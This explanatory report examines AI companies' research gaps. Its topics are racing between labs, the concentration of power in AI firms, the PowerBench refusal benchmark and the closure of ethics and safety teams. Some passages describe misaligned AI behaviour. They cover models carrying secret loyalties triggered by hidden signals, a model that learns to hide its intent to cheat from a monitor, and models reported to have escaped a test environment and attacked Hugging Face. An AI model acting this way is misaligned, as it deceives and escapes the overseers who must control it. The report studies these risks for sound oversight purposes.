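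To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need the rival's plans from before January, such as its training schedule, chip orders and target release dates, and would then check what changed. Surprise releases would be the most informative, since rivals couldn't have adjusted to them in advance. The researcher would also want to know why the plans changed, because delaying the product launch might have helped if the rival hurried because it was losing customers, but would have made no difference if it learned a technique from a published paper.

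AI companies know when they have changed their own plans, even though they don't have their rivals' plans. Anthropic, for example, could report how often it moved up a release or cut a test short after an OpenAI announcement. An independent body could then combine such reports from several companies. That would probably be safer than having competitors exchange release plans directly, which could break competition law.

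Public test scores can't replace those records because they don't show how rivals responded to a release. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. Epoch AI had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress.

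On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI can't have developed a new frontier model from scratch in eight days, so it must have been close to this level before Fable came out. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted about a week, so it would be naive to conclude from the index that Anthropic moved the frontier forward by four months. Fable may still have affected OpenAI's release date, and Anthropic's earlier models may have affected how much OpenAI spent on training.

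The usual rate of progress, 14 points a year, isn't a neutral baseline either. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. If competition caused some of that acceleration, the baseline already includes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

### Whether a careful company should be at the frontier

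Anthropic's chief executive defends its strategy in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to start what he calls a "race to the top" by showing that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially, so that others will compete on safety too.

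*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that when many developers can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. For example, whether criminals can use a model to attack computer networks depends on which safeguards its developer chose and how well the developer tested them.

Whether this argument works depends on the question missing from the Institute's agenda. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company improves the whole industry's safety practices enough to cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, but that each month by which it speeds up the race adds 0.2 points by leaving less time for safety research. The company then does more good than harm only if it speeds up the race by less than five months. Nobody knows the real figures, but Anthropic could help estimate the speedup in months.

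Amodei's view of timing makes the calculation more favourable to Anthropic. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right and early releases only moved the whole schedule forward, they did little harm. But if they also attracted money and competitors that make AI improve faster today, they shortened the period when he says extra time is most valuable.

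Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about. The company was preparing to sell shares, had been profitable for two quarters, and was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

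Jacob Coxon made a similar criticism when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, and were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

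Coxon had worked at both companies, so he could compare them, and he had little obvious reason to promote Anthropic's products as he left. But in the posts Huamani quotes, he doesn't identify a decision that others could check, such as managers cutting a test short to beat OpenAI. His account could also be true without anyone being dishonest, because each company might hurry for fear of the others even if all of them wanted to slow down.

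Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures the company should have in place as its models become more dangerous. The original 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause if its models outgrew those measures, but the company weakened this commitment in February 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", though they still ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+.

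The Decoder reports that Anthropic has since said it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. This condition is reasonable if pausing alone would only give the lead to less careful companies, but that is another untested claim about rivals. If Anthropic's releases make OpenAI and Google hurry, those two companies would probably hurry a little less if Anthropic stopped, even if they had promised nothing.

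Amodei's plan in September had the same condition. Its limits on the pace of development come in later steps, which need other companies and governments to agree. The only step Anthropic committed to alone was giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that he called for a slowdown while METR was still collecting evidence that his own company was speeding up.

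There is some evidence of a race to the top. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. He proposed that companies adopt common limits and not cross any of them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, responds with Anthropic's figures. It cautions that the measure doesn't reflect the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became much more capable.

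OpenAI and Anthropic matched each other's openness within weeks, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw the leading companies move away from promises to pause, which would require a far greater sacrifice.

Of three possible explanations for why Anthropic's agenda leaves out its effect on rivals, avoidance fits best, because a finding that Anthropic's releases speed up the race would undermine its reason for being at the frontier. Sincere concern about catastrophes can't explain the omission, since a faster race is one of the dangers Amodei warns about. The difficulty of the study is a better excuse, but the agenda includes questions that are at least as hard, such as how to slow an intelligence explosion. The outside evaluators could help test the avoidance explanation. If Anthropic lets them see why it chose each release date and publish what they find, it is leaving the question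 to people whom readers are more likely to believe. Limiting them to checking its safety procedures would make avoidance a more convincing explanation.

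## Concentration of power, including in the companies themselves

If one company pulled far ahead in the AI race, its leaders could gain an unusual amount of power over everyone else. Power concentration here means that a few people gather economic, political or military power with the help of AI. AI companies have discussed this danger openly and have written rules against it. Finding out whether those rules would stop a company's own leaders takes research.

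### How AI could concentrate power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. All three depend on AI much more capable than the systems that existed when the report was published.

One concern is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and some of them may refuse an order they find outrageous. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed only the leader, nobody would be left to refuse. A company or an army might adopt such systems just to save money or keep up with a rival, without anyone planning a coup.

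An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, where it seems to serve its users and obey the law but secretly works for one person or group. If a company used this AI to help build later models, the AI could pass the loyalty on to them, and some of those models might end up in a government or an army. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

The remaining danger is that a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves. They would then have better help with strategy, persuasion and hacking than anyone trying to stop them. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that companies already use some models they haven't released to the public.

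Forethought names the leaders of AI companies among the most likely culprits, along with heads of state and military officials. For hidden loyalties, it considers company leaders the greatest risk. They control how the company trains its models and who can use them, and they employ the people who would notice if something was wrong. There will be fewer such people as AI takes over more of the research, which it has begun to do at Anthropic. The argument holds even if today's leaders have good intentions, because their successors might be less scrupulous.

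Power could also concentrate slowly and legally. 80,000 Hours expects automation to shift income from workers to the owners of capital, which would make the companies with the best AI much richer. People who have lost their jobs can't strike. Governments would also lose a practical reason to look after their citizens if most tax came from AI companies instead of wages. If three AI companies paid 60 percent of a country's taxes, its finance minister would be reluctant to act against any of them, even if the country still held fair elections.

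Some factors also work against concentration. No company currently earns as much as 1 percent of the world's income, and competition could spread power by giving customers better and better models. The leading companies are also closely matched, with Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied in November 2026. Forethought thinks a coup is significantly more likely if a single project is at the frontier, but still sees a serious risk if there are several.

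Companies have supported some research on the slower route to concentrated power. For example, OpenAI's call for proposals from outside economists covered market concentration and bargaining power. These subjects are less sensitive than whether OpenAI's chief executive could misuse its models.

### What Anthropic's chief executive has said

Dario Amodei has been unusually direct about the danger from AI companies like his own. In a January 2026 essay, after discussing authoritarian governments, he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", as Axios reported. He said these companies control large data centres, know better than anyone how to use frontier models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He wrote that they could use their products to "brainwash" those people, and that their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny.

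Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that ordinary corporate governance probably can't handle this, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies could publicly promise not to privately build or stockpile military hardware, not to use their products for propaganda, and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Outsiders could check some of these promises. For example, the database of computing jobs that Dean and Larsen proposed would help them check the promise about computing power if it also recorded who ordered each job.

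Later in 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the danger to the East India Company, which came to act like a state. He worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and called for checks on both. He cited Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one example, but said the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

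The same essay proposes a law requiring outside tests of the most powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release only on these grounds. The list doesn't include abuse of power by a company's leaders. A tester might look for hidden loyalties under "loss of control", but that category may not cover a model that secretly obeys the chief executive, because a person still controls it.

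Amodei argues reasonably for a short list. A government that could block any model it considered a threat to the balance of power might use this authority against companies it disliked, and he wants protection against political favouritism. That is a reason to limit what the government may block, but the government could still require tests for hidden loyalties and publish the results.

Amodei's statements are evidence against a strong form of the avoidance explanation, since a chief executive who wanted people to ignore the subject would be unlikely to raise it. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic would publish bad news about itself, because a general warning about AI companies applies equally to OpenAI and Google and would harm Anthropic far less than a report that one of its own safeguards had failed.

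Anthropic has also hired someone to lead its work on AI and the rule of law, and its Institute plans to ask whether companies or governments should have the power to slow an intelligence explosion. Both steps could lead to valuable research, but neither is itself a research result.

### Rules that tell models to refuse

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, praises the document's seriousness and quotes its rule on abuse of power. Under this rule, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and this applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

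The rule is a response to the danger of an AI workforce loyal to one leader. If AI systems replace people who could have refused an order, someone has to train those systems to refuse it. Claude's constitution also includes an instruction not to favour Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users.

But Claude can follow the rule only if it recognises what is happening. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify what people say about themselves or their intentions, and that users may split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. An executive could do the same. According to the constitution, Claude isn't the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude have their own safeguards. But Anthropic's safeguards offer less protection when the person misusing Claude is in charge of them.

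The rule works only as long as Anthropic trains Claude to follow it, and a leader who controlled the next training run could remove it. It therefore protects better against an employee who misuses the existing model than against a chief executive who can order a new one. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, makes a related objection to the document's name. A constitution normally protects people by limiting their ruler's power, whereas Anthropic's is a guide for training and steering an AI.

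The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the company will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation, "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". It also says humanity should control how people use AI and how companies shape its behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* points to a further promise that, in products such as ChatGPT, the company will never intentionally use system messages to make the model less objective. System messages are standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything.

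OpenAI is wary of training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. It says this would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is also an argument about power, because a company that chose the moral views of an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people would have a lot of influence over those people.

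The two companies therefore worry about different abuses. A model that refuses on moral grounds can resist a bad leader, but the company chose those morals. Users make more of the moral choices when a model mostly follows instructions, but such a model may also be more useful to a bad leader, unless its few firm rules cover what the leader wants. Researchers could measure how often each kind of model helps with an abuse of power and how often it refuses a legitimate request.

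### How a company could test its own safeguards

A published rule doesn't show what would happen if a leader tried to break it. To find out, a company could have testers play a dishonest chief executive, with all the executive's permissions. The testers would try to use the company's best model without leaving a record, change a training run without a second person's approval, and get the company's AI agents to help them gain power illegitimately. The company would then publish how many attempts its staff and models had stopped.

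A safeguard that failed 14 percent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of stopping 20 attempts in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Stopping all 20 would therefore be good evidence that the safeguard usually works, but not that an executive who kept trying could never get past it.

The tests should include models that only staff can use, since a leader who wanted to abuse the company's technology would probably choose the most capable version. Forethought worries particularly about models without the usual restrictions and says security should stop even senior executives from getting unauthorised access to them.

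A company could also practise finding hidden loyalties. One team would train a small model to favour an invented executive, and another would try to work out whom it favoured. Anthropic has relevant experience from its work on deliberately misaligned models. This would be much less embarrassing than testing the real chief executive's powers, so a company that published only this kind of research could be avoiding the harder subject.

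### How much research outsiders have done

80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, who work on reducing the risk that AI will concentrate power, and even fewer who do so full time. Many more people in governments, universities and the legal system work on concentrated power in general. Some of what they know about courts, elections and monopolies would apply to AI companies, so the figure understates the expertise available.

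Very few people outside the AI companies study the subject. Fear of embarrassing findings can't explain this, because most outsiders have no AI company to protect. The subject is hard to study because the danger depends partly on future technology, there is little data, and nobody knows yet which safeguards work. 80,000 Hours thinks most people should keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire. Some of the companies' neglect may have similar causes, but if they are leaving the subject to outsiders, very few people are working on it.

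Researchers can't easily defend this neglect by saying that experts consider the risk small. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. 214 of the experts completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

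The experts gave power centralisation an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments did nothing new, and an 11 percent chance with practical, affordable countermeasures. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

The 18 percent figure covers more than the chance of a coup. Saeri and colleagues defined power centralisation to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. An expert who expected AI to make a few companies rich while greatly harming everyone else could have given a high estimate without expecting anyone to seize a government.

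The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 25 percent. The experts rated the severity only of risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, and people who specialise in a danger tend to worry about it more. Saeri and colleagues note that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey is better evidence that specialists take the risk seriously than that its probability is 18 percent.

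For nearly all 24 risks, the experts also said that companies developing general-purpose AI had a high or primary responsibility to act, and that governments and regulators had a similar responsibility. They would probably object to companies leaving the whole subject to others.

### What PowerBench measured

Outsiders can already study how publicly available models respond to people who want power. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They knew of no earlier evaluation of this kind. They wrote 576 English requests for help gaining power or reducing someone else's, in settings such as workplaces, markets and governments. They added 192 requests that wouldn't change anyone's power but that models often refuse for other reasons.

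| Type of request | What would change | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | Somebody else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| Power grab | The user takes power from somebody else | 23.6% |
| Comparison requests | Nobody's power changes | 20.3% |

Of the three kinds of request about power, every model refused power grabs most often and self-empowerment least often. A power grab combines a gain for the user with a loss for somebody else, but its refusal rate was 6 percentage points higher than the other two rates combined. Models also refused more often as more people stood to lose, from 13.8 percent of power grabs against an individual to 41.3 percent of those against a whole society.

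The models gave at least some help with nearly three-fifths of the requests to take power from a society. This is less alarming than it sounds because Martorell and colleagues deliberately left out harmful and illegal methods. People often take power from others legitimately, for example by winning an election or a competitor's licence. A high refusal rate could mean that a model is careful, or just that it is unhelpful. Models that often refused requests about power also tended to refuse the comparison requests.

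Models' average refusal rates for requests about power ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 percent. Companies don't specify in their rules which rate would be right. They could make their rules on abuse of power testable by publishing examples of requests that their models should refuse and similar ones that the models should accept.

Another AI model graded the answers and agreed with the majority of human graders on 88 percent of a sample of 60. The test covered only a model's first reply, so it doesn't measure how a persistent user would fare. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary check of eight models, turning it on reduced refusals on average.

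PowerBench could be adapted to test whether models openly favour a company. Martorell and colleagues varied the nationalities of the user and of the person or group who would lose power. American and Chinese models leaned in the same direction, so they showed no sign of favouring their own developers' countries. Researchers could vary company names instead, to see whether ChatGPT is more willing to help OpenAI take customers from Anthropic than the reverse.

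### Who could find a hidden loyalty

Tests like PowerBench would probably miss a hidden loyalty, because a model that has one might behave normally until it receives a secret signal. If the signal were a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be ten quadrillion possibilities, and trying a million every second would take more than 300 years. An outsider who found nothing after a month of testing would have very little evidence that the model had no hidden loyalty.

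Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. Only the company has all three, which is a strong argument for doing the research there.

The argument for having outsiders do the research is also stronger here than for most other subjects. If OpenAI studied whether ChatGPT makes people lonely, readers might suspect it of softening the results, but few would think that its chief executive had made people lonely on purpose. In an investigation of hidden loyalties, the chief executive is one of the suspects, and may also be able to dismiss the investigators or choose what they see, for instance by giving them a copy of the training data with the evidence removed. Universities may have a comparative advantage in judging how much power a company should have, but they can't inspect a model's training without the company's help.

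The best arrangement would probably give outside auditors inside access. They would need to keep their own records during training, so that nobody could replace the data afterwards. They would also need protection from dismissal by the people they were investigating, and the right to say publicly whether the company had refused them anything. METR had part of this arrangement when it assessed Anthropic, since it could disclose that the company had redacted material.

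Such an audit could reveal valuable training methods, so a company might have an honest reason to limit it. Auditors could protect those methods by keeping the details confidential and publishing only their conclusions. A credible audit would also benefit the company by making governments more willing to use its AI in sensitive systems. Forethought wants governments to require these safeguards from the companies they buy from.

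The employee-like access that Amodei has promised outside evaluators could be enough to review Anthropic's training code, depending on which employee's access they get. It may not be enough to check on senior executives, because most employees can't see what their chief executive asks the company's best models to do.

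## What happened to research when companies closed ethics and safety teams

Research that only insiders can do depends on the company employing people to do it. Between 2022 and 2026, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI closed teams that studied the ethics or safety of AI. News reports mostly focused on the leaders who left, so they are a poor guide to whether the research stopped.

| Team | Closed | Where the staff went | What happened to the research |
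|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | November 2022 | Lost their jobs | Stopped at Twitter |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | Mostly other Microsoft teams. The last seven or so lost their jobs | Rules and reviews continued in other teams |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Mostly the generative AI product group | Safety tools for models continued. Published bias testing shrank |
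| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Other OpenAI teams, Anthropic and start-ups | Continued |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Other OpenAI teams, though some people left | Economics continued. Some policy research moved outside |
| OpenAI, mission alignment | February 2026 | Other OpenAI teams | Its leader took a new research role and left five months later |

### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

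Twitter's team studied whether the site's algorithms treated people fairly. In 2021 it found that Twitter's photo-cropping software slightly favoured white people and women. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár and colleagues reported that the site's ranking boosted right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries. Twitter said it would need further analysis to find out why.

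Elon Musk bought Twitter a year later and laid off about half its staff, including the ethics team, on 4 November 2022. He said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. That explains why he cut jobs, but not why he cut the ethics team. Outsiders could have taken up the question about politicians, but within months Twitter made this harder by ending free access to its data. In March 2023 it published some of its ranking code, but not the data needed to see how the ranking worked in practice. If the division-of-labour explanation were right, we would expect Twitter to have made outside research easier.

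Some of the team's methods stayed in use elsewhere. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team, co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and helped run a public event in 2023 where about 2,200 people looked for faults in several companies' chatbots.

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers foresee how a product might hurt people. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them to other teams in October 2022 and laid off the rest five months later. In a recording of the October meeting, a manager told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. He said the team was changing, not disappearing.

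Microsoft's ethics team had warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written requests, could imitate living artists and take work from them. The team's researchers told Platformer that Microsoft began public tests of the tool without the fixes they had suggested. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to their suggestions.

The final layoffs were part of a cut of 10,000 jobs, less than 5 percent of Microsoft's workforce, so the decision to cut the whole team suggests that managers gave it a low priority. But Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said in 2024 that the number of people working on responsible AI had grown from 350 to more than 400. That figure doesn't show whether any of them still wrote warnings like the one about artists.

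Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the change would help it meet future needs. A month later it released Llama Guard, a model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content. Reuel and colleagues found increasingly vague reports, which suggests that research on bias did worse.

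### The Superalignment agenda

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Training on human feedback wouldn't be enough, because people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. OpenAI wanted to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute.

The team had to work out how AI can help people supervise tasks that are too hard for them, and how researchers can automatically find dangerous behaviour or signs of it inside a model. It also had to find out whether these methods would catch a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems.

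Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Sutskever, who was also on the board, voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and never came back to work after Altman returned. Both team leaders left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so people that it was closing the team and reassigning them.

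OpenAI said it had begun weeks earlier to integrate its long-term safety team's work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the company had started to break up the team before the team's leaders resigned.

Gizmodo (2024) reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. Within months he had joined Anthropic, where Leike had also gone, and Sutskever had started his own company. In August, a former employee told Fortune (2024) that the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one person's count, but it suggests that many of the specialists didn't stay after the reorganisation.

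One theory at the time was that OpenAI's managers had stopped expecting superintelligence soon and cut the team's resources to match. The Decoder notes that this doesn't fit well with Schulman's view that AGI could be only a few years away.

### The promise of 20 percent

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but many people remember a larger promise. Lawfare described it as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources for the Superalignment team, and a letter from five senators, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), also left out "secured to date". In its announcement, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said many teams would contribute.

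Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team, it never got close to the promised amount. Its quarterly compute budget was far smaller, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Five of the six said the shortage got worse after the attempt to fire Altman, when the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for it. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

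One of these people told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. The table shows three readings of the promise and the compute each would have required by the time the team closed in May 2024. It is based on an invented figure of 100,000 chips secured by OpenAI by July 2023, ten months earlier. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading | Total over four years | Due by mid-May 2024 |
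|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips throughout | 80,000 chip-years | About 17,000 chip-years |
| 5,000 chips throughout | 20,000 chip-years | About 4,300 chip-years |
| 1,000 chips for three years, then 17,000 | 20,000 chip-years | About 870 chip-years |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little compute and still have kept its promise. Nobody could show before July 2027 that it had broken the promise. But a company that planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year would have had no reason to hide that plan from the team.

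OpenAI later described the promise more broadly. NDTV (2024) reported that when the senators asked whether the company would keep the promise, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that it would allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years. Altman then wrote that the promise covered "safety efforts across the entire company" and that OpenAI had said so the previous July.

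The 2023 announcement doesn't support him. OpenAI said in it that many teams would contribute to aligning superintelligence, and that this work was in addition to its existing research on the safety of current models, misuse, bias and overreliance. If ordinary safety tests on ChatGPT count towards the 20 percent, the promise is much easier to keep. OpenAI already sets its compute budgets quarterly, so it could clear up most of the doubt by publishing how much compute went to aligning superintelligence in each quarter since July 2023.

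None of Kahn's sources suggested that OpenAI was afraid of what the team would find. The managers who refused its requests had many other uses for the chips, including products that earned money. So the episode is good evidence that safety research lost out to other priorities, but not that OpenAI was avoiding awkward results.

### What OpenAI published on the same questions

Before it closed, the team published a paper on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. According to Kahn, a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Several more papers appeared in the weeks after the team closed. In June 2024, OpenAI's *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* broke the model's internal activity into 16 million patterns, many of which people could interpret. The same month, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* described a model trained to point out mistakes in code. People who reviewed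 code with its help did better than people without it 60 percent of the time.

These papers answer parts of the first two questions on the team's list, but the researchers must have done most of the work before May. Papers from 2025 are better evidence that the agenda survived. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a weaker model could read a stronger one's written reasoning and catch it cheating. They also found that penalising the stronger model for thinking about cheating could teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

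OpenAI also studied the third question in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Its researchers trained models to give bad advice on a narrow subject and found that the models then misbehaved on unrelated ones. The researchers identified patterns inside the models linked to the misbehavior, and largely reversed it with a little more training on good answers.

OpenAI published Baker's result even though it is awkward for a company that sells reasoning models. But a list of papers can't show how much faster the research would have gone with the compute that OpenAI had promised, or whether the company still expected to solve the problem by 2027.

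### AGI Readiness and mission alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team asked whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could handle increasingly powerful AI. Brundage, who led it, says that the team and his earlier policy team started OpenAI's programme of outside testers, led work on its first system cards, and published research on AI regulation and the control of computing hardware. He left in October 2024, partly over limits on publishing, and the team closed at the same time. Its economists moved to work under OpenAI's new chief economist, the other staff joined various teams, and some projects went to a new mission alignment team. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its statement to Meyer.

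Brundage's reasons for leaving support the division-of-labour explanation. He thought outsiders were better placed to do some policy research, because people rightly question policy ideas from companies with money at stake and often dismiss their warnings as hype. He thought outsiders had this advantage less often in safety and security research. He expected to lose some information about the newest systems but thought enough of it was public for him to make his case. He has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, so part of the agenda continued elsewhere.

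It was unclear where other parts of the team's work would continue. One of his colleagues, who had worked on how to govern AI agents and on whether AI systems might be conscious, resigned soon after the team closed. She told her co-workers that she couldn't see a place at OpenAI to continue this kind of research.

Meyer reports that Brundage's job had already narrowed. Some of his near-term policy work had gone to Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, whom OpenAI had hired to deal with governments. They may have done that work well, but they did it as representatives of the company.

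Altman announced OpenAI's mission alignment team, which had about seven members, in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. According to Data Phoenix, the team explained OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, and checked that the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved all the team's members elsewhere. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. Achiam became "chief futurist", a job studying how the world will change in response to AI.

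The name of OpenAI's mission alignment team caused some confusion. Gizmodo called the team the apparent successor to Superalignment, but the two worked on very different questions. OpenAI still had a separate technical alignment team, whose blog and job advert TechCrunch quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Closing the mission alignment team therefore probably did little to reduce OpenAI's technical research, but it removed a group that could ask whether the company was doing what it said it would.

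Research on society-wide effects had passed from AGI Readiness to Achiam's team and then to Achiam himself, so it lost its leader again when he resigned in early July 2026. At almost the same time, OpenAI started a team called Strategic Futures. Its leader, Ball (2026), announced that it would help the company's leadership "shape frontier AI policy". The team could revive some of Brundage's agenda, but helping executives influence policy is a different job from publishing research that might include recommendations for governments to restrict the company.

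### The 2026 reorganisations at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that OpenAI had now put safety staff under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. Gizmodo reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, mentioned the continuing demands on safety when he explained the change to Wired.

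The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the newspaper had described much the same arrangement. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that the work was divided by subject, and disagree mainly about whether the result still counts as a team.

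Dividing the work could matter for risks that involve several subjects. For example, a model might use its hacking skills to steal data on dangerous viruses. A cybersecurity group could pass the model because it can't break into the best-defended networks, and a biology group could pass it because it doesn't know enough about viruses without the stolen data. Somebody has to consider both results together. OpenAI says Jain does this, which is plausible if she has the time and the authority to stop a release.

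The changes came shortly after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The Preparedness team still existed then, so closing it can't have caused the incident. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios doesn't report what she was working on or who took it over, so her departure doesn't show what happened to any research.

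### Does spreading specialists out make safety work better?

Companies argue that safety research has more effect when teams throughout the company do it than when a separate team does. A researcher who sits with the engineers learns about a feature while they can still change it, whereas a separate team may not see it until a week before launch. Several safety experts told The Information that keeping Superalignment apart from OpenAI's other researchers may have been a mistake, partly because it created an "us-versus-them dynamic". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they wanted a tight feedback loop between safety work and the models under development.

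OpenAI's GPT-4o update supports this argument, because the company had not turned its research on emotional reliance into a release test. Rohin Shah's remark about how hard it is to fit known safety measures into Gemini also supports it.

Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to make sure safety work gets resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment's experience weakens this view, because managers turned down the team's requests even though it had a famous leader and a public promise of compute. Meyer also reports that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its original launch in May 2024, when both Superalignment and Preparedness still existed.

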